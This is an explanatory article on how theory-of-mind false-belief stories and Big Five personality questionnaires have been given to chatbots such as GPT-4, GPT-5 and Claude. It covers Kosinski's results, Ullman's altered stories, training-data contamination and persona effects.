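# Theory-of-mind, Big Five and Myers-Briggs tests given to AI chatbots

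## What the tests measure in people and what a chatbot is

Psychologists made theory-of-mind tests and personality questionnaires to study people. Since 2023 researchers have also given them, often with little change, to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a theory-of-mind test, the respondent hears a story and must work out what someone in it believes, and the answer is marked right or wrong. A personality questionnaire, which has no right answers, collects what respondents say about themselves, and the score describes their usual ways of feeling and behaving. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, takes the field's name from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Much of the dispute over the scores arises because a model has taken the place of the human subject.

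### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne story

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) article about a chimpanzee. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states such as wanting, knowing, believing or pretending to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe a mental state directly, only infer it, and because the inference helps predict what the other individual will do.

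Premack and Woodruff showed their chimpanzee, Sarah, short videos of an actor in a cage trying to get bananas that, for example, hung too high or lay beyond the bars. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and was correct on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had grasped what the actor wanted, but they also listed other explanations. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it, or picked what she would have done herself. They admitted that this first experiment could not decide between the explanations. Theory-of-mind tests have had the same problem ever since, because a right answer does not show how the respondent reached it.

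The false-belief task closes off some of the easier routes. It is a story in which a character believes something that the listener knows to be untrue, and the question is what the character will think or do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983 with a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out. The best-known version has two dolls, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used it in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*

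In the Sally-Anne test, each doll has a container: Sally's is a basket and Anne's is a box. Sally leaves her marble in the basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to the box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story.

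The test works because Anne moves the marble. If she left it alone, a child could answer correctly by pointing to where the marble is, without thinking about Sally. Once the marble is in the box, that answer is wrong, and the child has to keep Sally's outdated belief about where the marble is separate from where it actually is. Psychologists therefore take a pass as evidence that a child distinguishes what is in someone's mind from what is in the world.

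Children start to pass false-belief tests at about four. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that half of the answers were right at 44 months. Children did better than chance from 48 months and worse than chance at 41 months and below. A confused child would guess and be right half the time, but the youngest children in the pool, at 30 months, were wrong more than 80 percent of the time, pointing to where the object really was. Results did not differ significantly between dolls and living people as characters, or between tests in which the experimenter moved an object and tests that used a container with surprising contents, such as a crayon box full of candies, and asked what Mary, who had never looked inside, would think was in it.

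Researchers disagree about whether children first understand false beliefs at about age four. In some experiments, infants look at things or help people in ways that seem to take account of another person's false belief. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025), some researchers credit these infants with a real understanding of belief, while others think a simple rule could explain the behavior, such as that people go to where they last saw something. Following that rule would also give the right answer to the Sally-Anne story.

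Even when a person passes a theory-of-mind test, the result therefore needs further scrutiny. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, adopt two conditions for a sound test from earlier work. The respondent must attribute to someone a mental state that differs from its own, and it must not be possible to pass using an easier process than theory of mind. The Sally-Anne test clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the test-taker, because a program trained on much of the internet can use different shortcuts from a four-year-old.

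### The Big Five, rating scales and reverse-keyed items

The Big Five grew out of the assumption that people have coined words for most of the differences between persons that matter in daily life. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and collected almost 18,000 terms that distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Raymond Cattell reduced about 4,500 of these, the words for lasting traits, to 35 variables. Later researchers had people rate themselves and their peers on similar lists and looked for ratings that rise and fall together. Friends who call someone talkative, for example, also tend to call that person assertive and energetic. As John, Naumann and Soto (2008) recount in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, researchers repeatedly found the same five clusters. Lewis Goldberg named them the Big Five in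 1981, using "Big" because each one covers many narrower characteristics.

The items (statements or questions) in the table come from a 50-item questionnaire in the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. OpenStax's *Big Five Scale description*, which covers a 20-item short form, also uses the items in the third column as its examples.

| Trait | A high scorer is | Sample item | Reverse-keyed item |
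|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | talkative, assertive, energetic | Am the life of the party. | Don't talk a lot. |
| Agreeableness | good-natured, cooperative, trustful | Sympathize with others' feelings. | Insult people. |
| Conscientiousness | orderly, responsible, dependable | Get chores done right away. | Shirk my duties. |
| Neuroticism | moody, easily upset | Have frequent mood swings. | Am relaxed most of the time. |
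| Openness | imaginative, intellectual, independent-minded | Have a vivid imagination. | Am not interested in abstract ideas. |

Some questionnaires, including the IPIP's, reverse the scoring of neuroticism and call the trait emotional stability, so a high score means low neuroticism. Openness is also called intellect or imagination.

Respondents rate each statement on a scale, here from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). For an ordinary item, the rating is the score. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item counts as a low score on the trait, so the scorer reverses the rating, changing 5 to 1 and 4 to 2 but leaving 3 as it is. Under the IPIP rules, the scorer then adds up the item scores for each trait.

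Mixing the two kinds of item encourages people to read each one. It also limits how much a respondent who agrees with everything can distort the score. The 50-item questionnaire has ten items for extraversion, five keyed each way. Someone who marks 5 for all ten claims both to be the life of the party and not to talk a lot, and scores 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, the exact middle of a range that runs from 10 to 50. If all ten items were keyed towards extraversion, the same answers would score 50, the maximum. Psychologists use the term "response bias" for a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says.

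According to the IPIP, the order of the items and the number of response options make little difference to people's results, so researchers can choose almost any layout. The same cannot be assumed for chatbots. The standard instructions also fit chatbots poorly. They tell respondents to compare themselves with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, and then to rate statements about leaving their belongings around and talking to people at parties.

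A Myers-Briggs test sorts people into sixteen types, each with a four-letter label such as INTJ, based on four either-or preferences: extravert or introvert, sensing or intuiting, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. The test grew out of Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. It is popular with the public, but personality researchers mostly prefer the Big Five.

### Reliability and validity

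Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently the test gives the same result, across its items or when repeated. Validity is whether it measures what its makers say it measures.

Suppose a school tests intelligence by measuring the circumference of each pupil's head. The tape gives the same figure on Monday and on Friday, and two teachers agree on it almost to the millimetre. But as a test of intelligence it is close to worthless, however often the school repeats it. Inconsistency is an easier flaw to spot. If a pupil's score swings widely from one day to the next, the test cannot be a good measure of a lasting trait.

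To check a test's validity, psychologists may ask whether scores predict something outside the test, such as job performance, or whether the pattern of scores fits the theory behind it. The false-belief task has some support of the second kind. Wellman and colleagues note that children with autism who reason competently about physical things often fail it, while children with Down syndrome of the same mental age often pass. A test of general intelligence would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

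Such evidence comes from people and supports using the tests on people. Ye and colleagues single out the question of whether a trait means the same thing in a language model as in a human being, which they call construct equivalence. A questionnaire with decades of good results in people can still fail to measure the intended trait in a chatbot.

### From base model to persona

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained to predict text. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) show in *Understanding Large Language Models*. For any stretch of text, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. During training, it makes these predictions on an enormous quantity of books, articles and websites, and the training process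 adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve them. The result is a base model. Its training text may well include the Sally-Anne story and the questionnaires, with their scoring keys. Researchers call this contamination, and it can cause a test meant to measure ability to measure memory instead.

A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of requests and suitable replies, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Human raters then judge its replies, and more training makes the kind they preferred more frequent. Many recent systems are also reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

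The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same questionnaire can therefore get different answers on two runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary, and researchers often set it to zero to make their results easier to repeat.

The training text contains millions of speakers, including villains in novels, advice columnists, scientists and teenage diarists. To predict what comes next in a diary, a model has to continue in the diarist's voice. A base model can therefore write as almost anyone, depending on how the text it is given begins. Instruction tuning makes one voice the default, typically that of a polite and helpful assistant. The character a model speaks as is its persona. The company that runs the chatbot can adjust the persona with a system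 prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, and users can change it by asking the chatbot to answer as another character. Neither the system prompt nor the user's request alters the model's internal numbers, but as Ye and colleagues point out, instructions to play a role can change the personality and values that the answers show.

### Whose mind, whose personality?

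A human's test score is about the person who filled in the form, but it is less clear what a chatbot's score is about. A score of 45 out of 50 on extraversion could describe the chatbot's usual persona, which comes from the developer's training, or that persona plus whatever the system prompt added. It is harder to see how the score could describe the underlying model, which can produce a shy speaker about as readily as a loud one.

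A company that wants to know how its customer-service chatbot will come across has good reason to test the persona, using the same instructions the chatbot will have when it talks to customers. But a score that one line of instruction can reverse is weaker evidence that the model has a character of its own.

In a theory-of-mind test, a model playing a three-year-old might say that Sally will look in the box. That answer is wrong, but it may accurately portray a three-year-old. Premack and Woodruff made a similar point when discussing what their chimpanzee might be doing. They noted that to behave as a three-year-old would, one must first know what a three-year-old knows. A persona's failure therefore does not prove that the model lacks the ability. The personality questionnaires record only a description that the persona gives, not an ability.

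Researchers can set aside part of this problem by studying only behaviour. Ye and colleagues use words like "personality" for regular patterns in a model's output and make no claim about a psychological state behind them. De Haan and colleagues treat a model that acts as if it has a skill as having that skill. Even on those terms, researchers have three questions to answer. The first is whether the chatbot passes the test, or what profile it gets if the test can't be passed or failed. The second is whether the score is stable when someone rewords the story, reorders the items or changes the persona. The third is what produces the score, which could be some way of keeping track of other people's beliefs, a settled character, or only a memory of published tests and a habit of agreeing.

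## Theory-of-mind stories and the first passing scores

To give a chatbot a false-belief test, a researcher sends it a short story and the beginning of a sentence about one of the characters, then looks at the word the model puts next. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave such stories to 11 language models and printed several trials in full. The answers in the example below come from the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, the most successful of the 11.

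### One trial, step by step

In the story, a bag is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label without looking inside. This is an unexpected-contents task, like the one with the crayon box full of candies. The words "popcorn" and "chocolate" appear equally often, so a model cannot find the answer by picking the more common word.

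GPT-4 then completed two sentences, each in a fresh session. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of. GPT-4 correctly wrote "popcorn", which suggests that it had followed the facts. In the other, Sam calls a friend and tells them what she "has just found a bag full of". GPT-4 wrote "chocolate", which is also correct because Sam knows only what the label says. Kosinski then raised the temperature from 0 to 1 and generated 1,000 completions of each sentence, all with the correct word.

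A model could complete the false-belief story correctly without considering what Sam believes, by repeating the label or by treating characters in such stories as always mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three true-belief controls, slightly changed versions of the story in which Sam's belief is correct. In one, she looks into the bag before she reads the label. In another, the label correctly reads "popcorn". In the third, a cousin calls and tells her what is in the bag, and she believes it. Each time Sam should tell her friend "popcorn", and GPT-4 completed the sentence that way. It was least consistent when Sam had looked inside, where 11.5 percent of the 1,000 completions still had "chocolate".

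Swapping popcorn and chocolate in all four stories gives eight scenarios, which make up one task. A model that always answers with the word on the label gets the belief question right in four of the eight. One that always names the real contents gets six right, and one that always assumes Sam is wrong gets two.

Kosinski's other kind of task follows the Sally-Anne story. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves it to a box, and John comes home wanting to play with it. In the controls, John watches the move, Mark calls him about it, or Mark puts the cat back in the basket. Kosinski also gave GPT-4 this story one sentence at a time. After John put the cat in the basket, the probability of GPT-4 answering that he would look there rose to about 100 percent, and it stayed there after Mark moved the cat. GPT-4's answer about the cat's actual location changed to the box.

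### Forty tasks, eleven models

Kosinski used 20 tasks of each kind. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data dated from before September 2021. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised these stories, though their training data probably included many similar ones.

Each task has eight scenarios with two sentences to complete in each, and all 16 answers must be correct to solve it. Someone who knew the facts of every story but flipped a coin on the eight belief questions would solve a task with probability (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. They would solve an average of 0.16 tasks out of 40. Someone who flipped a coin for all 16 answers would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of solving each task.

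The smaller and older models solved none of the 40 tasks. GPT-3-davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 5 percent. GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and GPT-3.5 (March 2023) each solved 20 percent, far more than chance would explain. GPT-4 solved 75 percent, including 18 of the 20 container tasks but only 12 of the 20 moved-object tasks.

The strict rule makes these scores lower than the share of answers the models got right. A model that gets each answer right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets all 16 right in 0.9^16 of the tasks, or about 19 percent. GPT-3.5's score is therefore consistent with getting about 90 percent of answers right, and GPT-4's with about 98 percent. These figures are rough because real errors probably cluster in the harder stories.

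Kosinski puts GPT-4 level with six-year-olds by comparing its score with the average from 178 studies of children that Wellman and colleagues pooled. No six-year-old took Kosinski's battery, and Kosinski notes that human studies usually use less strict scoring. A child who had to give 16 correct answers per task would presumably do worse than the pooled average.

The true-belief controls lowered the models' scores. Kosinski's first version, in February 2023, lacked them, and davinci-003 scored 90 percent. Its score fell to 60 percent when Kosinski revised the stories at reviewers' request, and to 20 percent with the controls, so much of its early success did not depend on what the character knew. GPT-4 dropped only from 95 to 75 percent. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), has the same final scores.

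Kosinski grants that memory of similar stories, or unknown patterns in the wording, probably explains some of the correct answers, but argues that neither easily explains solving eight matched scenarios in a row. Among his critics, Ullman had already made davinci-003 fail by altering the stories, and Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, asked for the kind of controls against associative learning that researchers use with animals.

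### Hints, irony and faux pas

False-belief stories cover only a small part of how people work out each other's thoughts. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests, each in 15 separate chats, to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, Meta's openly available chatbot. They compared the answers with those of 250 adults, about 50 per test. The GPT models took the tests in April 2023. Follow-up experiments brought the total number of human participants to 1,907.

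| Test | What the respondent must work out | GPT-4 against adults | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | where someone will look for a moved object | level | level | level |
| Irony | whether a remark is ironic | above | below | below |
| Hinting | what an indirect remark asks for | above | level | below |
| Strange stories | why someone says something that is not literally true | above | level | below |
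| Faux pas | whether a speaker knew that a remark would hurt | below | far below | above |

For example, a friend beside a closed window might hint that they want it opened by saying it is hot in here. GPT-4 did modestly better than people on the hinting test, with accuracy of about 100 percent compared with about 90 percent, according to *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026). Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for the four tests that were already public. GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals, which is evidence that it had not simply memorised the answers.

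Almost all the people and models scored full marks on false belief, but the task may not have been equally hard for both. People have to set aside what they themselves know, and Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model with no viewpoint of its own may have nothing to set aside. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) partly fits this idea. Adults overestimated the chance that a character would look where the object really was, while GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100 percent to the place where the character believed it was. But GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, gave that place only 12 to 35 percent, so some models do have trouble with the task.

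In one story from the faux pas test, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the correct answer to this type of question is no in every story. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but usually answered that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. The two GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses.

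Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might come up with several possibilities but be unable to rank them. Or it might identify the most likely one but not commit to it. To decide between these, they asked GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then got every item right, which favours the third explanation, excessive caution.

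The speaker is ignorant in every one of these stories, so a model that always chose "didn't know" would also get full marks. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories in three versions each, with a remark that suggested ignorance, suggested knowledge or left the matter open, and gave them to the models and to 900 more people. GPT-4's answers moved in the right direction with each change. In the open version it declined to choose in 42 of 90 responses, whereas people did so in 28 of 303. LLaMA2-70B answered about the same whether the remark suggested knowledge or left the matter open, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those that had none. It probably outscored the human participants on the original test because it tended to attribute ignorance.

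Strachan and colleagues propose that the GPT models' caution may result from training meant to stop them making things up, but their experiments did not test this. It's also debatable whether the cautious answer is a mistake, since the story doesn't state what Lisa knew and the answer scored as correct is the guess that most people would make.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In a harder kind of story, one character thinks about what another character thinks. In one example, Sally and Anne are in a park with an ice-cream van by the fountain. Anne runs home for her wallet. The driver tells Sally that he is moving to the swings, and later, without Sally's knowledge, he tells Anne too. Sally then hears that Anne has gone to buy ice cream. Sally thinks Anne went to the fountain, because she doesn't know that the driver told Anne about the move.

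In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues compared 11 models, four base and seven instruction-tuned, with 37 children aged seven and eight. They tested the models in late spring 2023 on stories that included Sally-Anne and the ice-cream van. Most of the larger models beat the children on the plain Sally-Anne story. Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did so on the ice-cream van story, and both scored well below the children on an entirely new story that the researchers wrote with the same structure.

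The seven-year-olds the models beat had low scores, though. They averaged 0.45 out of 1 on the plain story and 0.225 on the nested one, at an age when most children pass the plain story easily. They had to read from a screen and type their answers, and two of the three points were for explaining why, so their scores partly reflected how well they could type.

The models did better on the Strange Stories. In one, a girl who hoped for a rabbit unwraps a pile of books and says she is happy with them. GPT-4 came close to full marks, and the larger instruction-tuned models' scores changed little on new versions of the stories. The researchers also gave an unpublished test of nested beliefs, based on the Imposing Memory test, to 36 children aged nine and ten. Only GPT-4 clearly did better than the children. Across all three tests, most of the 11 models scored below the children, and no base model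 reached their level.

Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning helps because it rewards a model for taking the other party in a conversation into account. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that base models may have the knowledge but the test format does not bring it out. Format certainly mattered for Davinci-003, which did worse on their open questions than on Kosinski's sentence-completion test.

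In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between two Google models. PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the same size and had the same initial training, but only Flan-PaLM had instruction tuning. Flan-PaLM got 84 percent of nested-belief statements right, and PaLM got 59 percent.

Their test goes up to the sixth order, meaning six mental states in a chain, as in the invented example "Anna thinks that Ben hopes that Carla believes that David knows that Emma wants Frank to think she is ill." Studies number the orders differently. Van Duijn and colleagues call the Sally-Anne story first-order, while Street and colleagues class Kosinski's stories of that kind as second-order. Respondents read one of seven stories of about 200 words and judged whether a statement about it was true or false. Half of the 140 statements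 concerned nested mental states, and half concerned plain facts to check comprehension. The researchers collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. They tested GPT-4 in January 2024.

| Order | GPT-4 (% correct) | Flan-PaLM (% correct) | Adults (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 |
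| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 |
| All | 89 | 84 | 90 |

Street and colleagues write that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at the sixth order, but the evidence is thin. Each order had only 14 different statements, presented in four ways to get 56 answers, and GPT-4 led by 6 answers at the sixth. The researchers' own statistical test found no significant difference there. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better. The human figures are also majority verdicts, because the researchers counted a statement as correct if more than half of the people who saw it judged it correctly. GPT-4 roughly matched a crowd's judgment, which may be better or worse than a typical individual's.

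It's also hard to be sure that a nested question requires nested thinking. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) checked three other tests, whose stories are generated by computer programs, and found that in one of them only 2.5 percent of the fourth-order questions required the reader to keep all four levels apart. In most of the rest, two levels or fewer were enough. Street and colleagues wrote their stories by hand, so this figure does not apply to them, but a high-order question is not necessarily difficult.

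### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

All of these GPT-4 scores date from 2023 and early 2024, and OpenAI has long since replaced that model. In the nearest thing to a rerun on newer models, de Haan and colleagues gave GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and others the same three kinds of test that van Duijn's group used. Scores on the Strange Stories were close to perfect, and Claude got every one right whether its step-by-step reasoning was on or off. De Haan and colleagues put less weight on good Sally-Anne scores, because the story is so famous and their three versions of it share a structure.

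Once models answer nearly all theory-of-mind stories correctly, the stories can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games instead. Mentalization here means using theory of mind to guide one's own choices. The players were 251 people and four models: GPT-5 (August 2025 version), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek chatbot.

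In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the player's habits and accounted for how its own choices affected the player, so anyone who settled into a routine did badly. GPT-4.1 shirked about 95 percent of the time and earned 18.5 points a round, while GPT-5 earned 26.6, about the same as people. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its earnings rose to 27.8.

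This suggests that the model could reason about its opponent but didn't do so unprompted. Gemini's results are harder to explain this way, because the same instruction raised its earnings from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were right less often than chance. Players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped Gemini partly by making it switch more often.

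The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication, and only people, GPT-5 and DeepSeek played it. The models chose between the letters J, Q and Z because they tend to favour certain options under the usual names. GPT-5 outscored people against all three programs. It did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. But the conditions favoured GPT-5, which had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit. People had three seconds per move and had to rely on memory.

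## What happens when the stories are altered

A model that passes a false-belief test may have worked out what the character believes, or it may have learned how such stories usually go. The Sally-Anne story appeared in print in 1985, and textbooks, articles and web pages have since retold it with other names and objects. A model could learn from these retellings that when one character leaves and another moves an object, the answer is the object's old location. This rule gives the right answer for every ordinary version of the story, including new ones, without any reasoning about beliefs.

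The simpler worry is that a chatbot has memorized the test stories word for word. Keller and Eisenmann think that GPT-4's training data probably included the older sets of stories. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI does not publish that data. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* that OpenAI did acknowledge training GPT-4 on test questions from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models. One of the six theory-of-mind tests in their study comes from BIG-bench.

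A few developers do publish their training data, so researchers can search it for test stories. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, looked for their 192 test stories in the training data of two families of open models, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. They found no copies in the instruction-tuning examples. A web crawl used in the earlier stage of training had visited the pages where the stories are stored but had not captured the stories themselves.

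The 192 stories have the same plot as the Sally-Anne story, so a model could have learned the plot even if a search finds no matches for the stories. To test for this, researchers change a detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong.

### The transparent bag

Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) starts with a story from the first version of Kosinski's study. Sam cannot see into a bag of popcorn and reads its label, which says "chocolate". Asked to complete a sentence about what Sam believes the bag is full of, GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99 percent.

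Ullman then made the bag transparent plastic, added that you can see what is inside, and dropped the sentence about Sam not being able to see. Sam still reads the label, but she can now see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 percent and "popcorn" 0.

The model did better on a less direct question. When completing a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, it gave "popcorn" 58 percent and "chocolate" 36 percent. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but he traced it to a double space he had typed before one of the sentences. A person would not have noticed the extra space, but it was enough to make "chocolate" the more likely answer.

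He tried seven more changes, three to the popcorn story and four to the one in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box. The percentages are for sentences about what the character believes or thinks.

| Change to the story | Why the familiar answer is now wrong | GPT-3.5's probability for the familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label | She knows about the popcorn | 97% |
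| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | She knows about the popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are see-through | John can see the cat | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John can see the cat | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John knows about the move | 97% |
| The question is about Mark | Mark moved the cat himself | 99% |

Ullman does not think these failures should be averaged with the successes. Suppose a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails on 213 × 261. Its average is 99 percent, but the one failure suggests that it memorised a table and never learned to multiply. This is a good argument against claiming that a model has a general ability. It is less useful for finding out what went wrong, since a model can fail the transparent-bag story even if it has no difficulty reasoning about beliefs.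 In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed that story a little at a time to see which step caused the models to fail. They concluded that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. Ullman also acknowledges that the "on" story may reveal a weakness in understanding scenes.

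### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

Shapira and colleagues turned Ullman's examples into a larger test and gave it to the March 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 got 97.5 percent of the belief questions right on Kosinski's original moved-object stories, but none right when the stories used see-through containers or replaced "in" with "on". Davinci-002, an older and weaker model, did worse than GPT-4 on the original stories but got 66.7 and 71.4 percent right on the two altered versions, respectively.

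Their title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. They suggest that the model's hints come from two sources. People seldom write down the obvious, so few stories describe a man seeing his cat and walking over to it, and a model that predicts text leans towards the more surprising version. Instruction tuning may add to this by training models to treat every detail in a request as relevant, including a label that the character cannot read.

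*Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models fail on altered stories because of details that change what the character can know, and not simply because any unusual detail confuses them. The researchers wrote seven new base stories, altered each in up to ten ways, and put the resulting 1,088 questions to six open models from 2023 and 2024. The models averaged 67.2 percent on the unaltered stories and 66.7 percent when the researchers had only added irrelevant information. They averaged 38.9 percent when the containers were transparent and 32.9 percent when "in" was changed to "on". Llama-3-70B, the best of the six, scored 100 percent on the unaltered stories, 42.9 percent with transparent containers and 20 percent with "on". Each of these percentages is based on at most 14 questions, so the size of any single drop is uncertain,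 but the pattern across the models is fairly clear.

Nickel and colleagues also asked the models to note the character's belief after every sentence before answering. This raised the average score on unaltered stories to 89.6 percent, but its effect on altered stories varied. Scores rose from 36.1 to 61.1 percent when a known trickster gave the character false information, but fell from 37.6 to 25.5 percent on another type of altered story. In one example of that type, Esther shakes an unopened present, hears small pieces, and remembers telling her parents that truffles are the only sweets she likes. She should expect truffles, though the box contains licorice.

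None of those six was a reasoning model. De Haan and colleagues tested four that were: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini. Ullman's stories had been public for years by then and might have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. In their version of the transparent bag, Jake finds a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" but full of toys. GPT-5, Claude and R1 said that Jake believes it contains toys, and Grok got half marks. All four also did well when a friend had warned Jake, or when he had written the label himself.

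Users can switch off Claude's reasoning, so its results with and without reasoning can be compared directly. Excluding the two hardest alterations, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning and 7 without. Without reasoning, it answered that Jake, who had just filled the box with toys and labelled it "nike shoes", would believe his own label. When asked why, it changed its answer, for which the scoring allows half marks. De Haan and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and that reasoning helps it find the right answer more reliably.

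The two hardest alterations were making the containers see-through and replacing "in" with "on" in the moved-object story. GPT-5 got half marks on the see-through version, and all the other scores on these two alterations were zero. In the "on" story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room, where the flower is now in plain view. Claude's summary of its reasoning called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Such summaries do not always show how a model reached its answer, but a model that recognised the plot and reasoned no further would be expected to make this mistake.

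De Haan and colleagues prefer another explanation. They argue that people picture the room and see the flower at once, while a model has to derive the same thing from words in several steps. The contrast with the shoe-box story partly supports them. The models passed that story, which includes a statement that you can see what is inside. In the moved-object version, the reader has to infer this from the mention of an aquarium and a transparent bag.

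There is also some doubt about the marking. In Ullman's "on" story, John looks around the room when he gets back. But Adu only enters, and the next sentence says he doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a careful person might answer that Adu will head for the chest. How many people would give that answer is unknown, because Ullman, Nickel and colleagues, and de Haan and colleagues tested their altered stories only on models.

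### When the character saw the move

People have been tested on one simple alteration, the true-belief control, in which the character watches the object being moved. Two studies from 2026 used the same 192 passages, consisting of 16 versions each of 12 stories. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study, either while Ed watches or without him seeing. The final sentence is about either where Ed "thinks" the keys are or where he "goes to get" them. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "hall" and "study". The other versions change the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model gains nothing by always repeating the last one.

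Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. In 14 of them, the answers depended reliably on whether the character had seen the object being moved. The best model got 74.5 percent right, and the average was 56.4 percent, not far above guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. In an earlier experiment, 613 adults each read one passage, and 82.7 percent of their answers were correct.

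Adults gave the wrong answer to about one short story in six, although discussions of these tests often assume that people get everything right. All 41 models still scored below the adults, and whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. However, these models were fairly small, and none reasoned in writing before answering.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the passages to 17 open models and separated the results by wording. The table lists their figures for three sizes of the OLMo 2 base model, where size means the number of internal values that training adjusts.

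| Story and final sentence | 7 billion (% correct) | 13 billion (% correct) | 32 billion (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed missed the move, "goes to get" | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| Ed missed the move, "thinks" | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| Ed saw the move, "goes to get" | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Ed saw the move, "thinks" | 69 | 19 | 35 |

On the usual test alone, with a false belief and the word "thinks", the middle model scores 94 percent. But when Ed has watched the keys being moved to the study, the model still wrongly names the old place about four times in five. Over both kinds of story, it is right 56 percent of the time. When the wording is "goes to get" instead of "thinks", the smallest model nearly always names the place where the keys really are.

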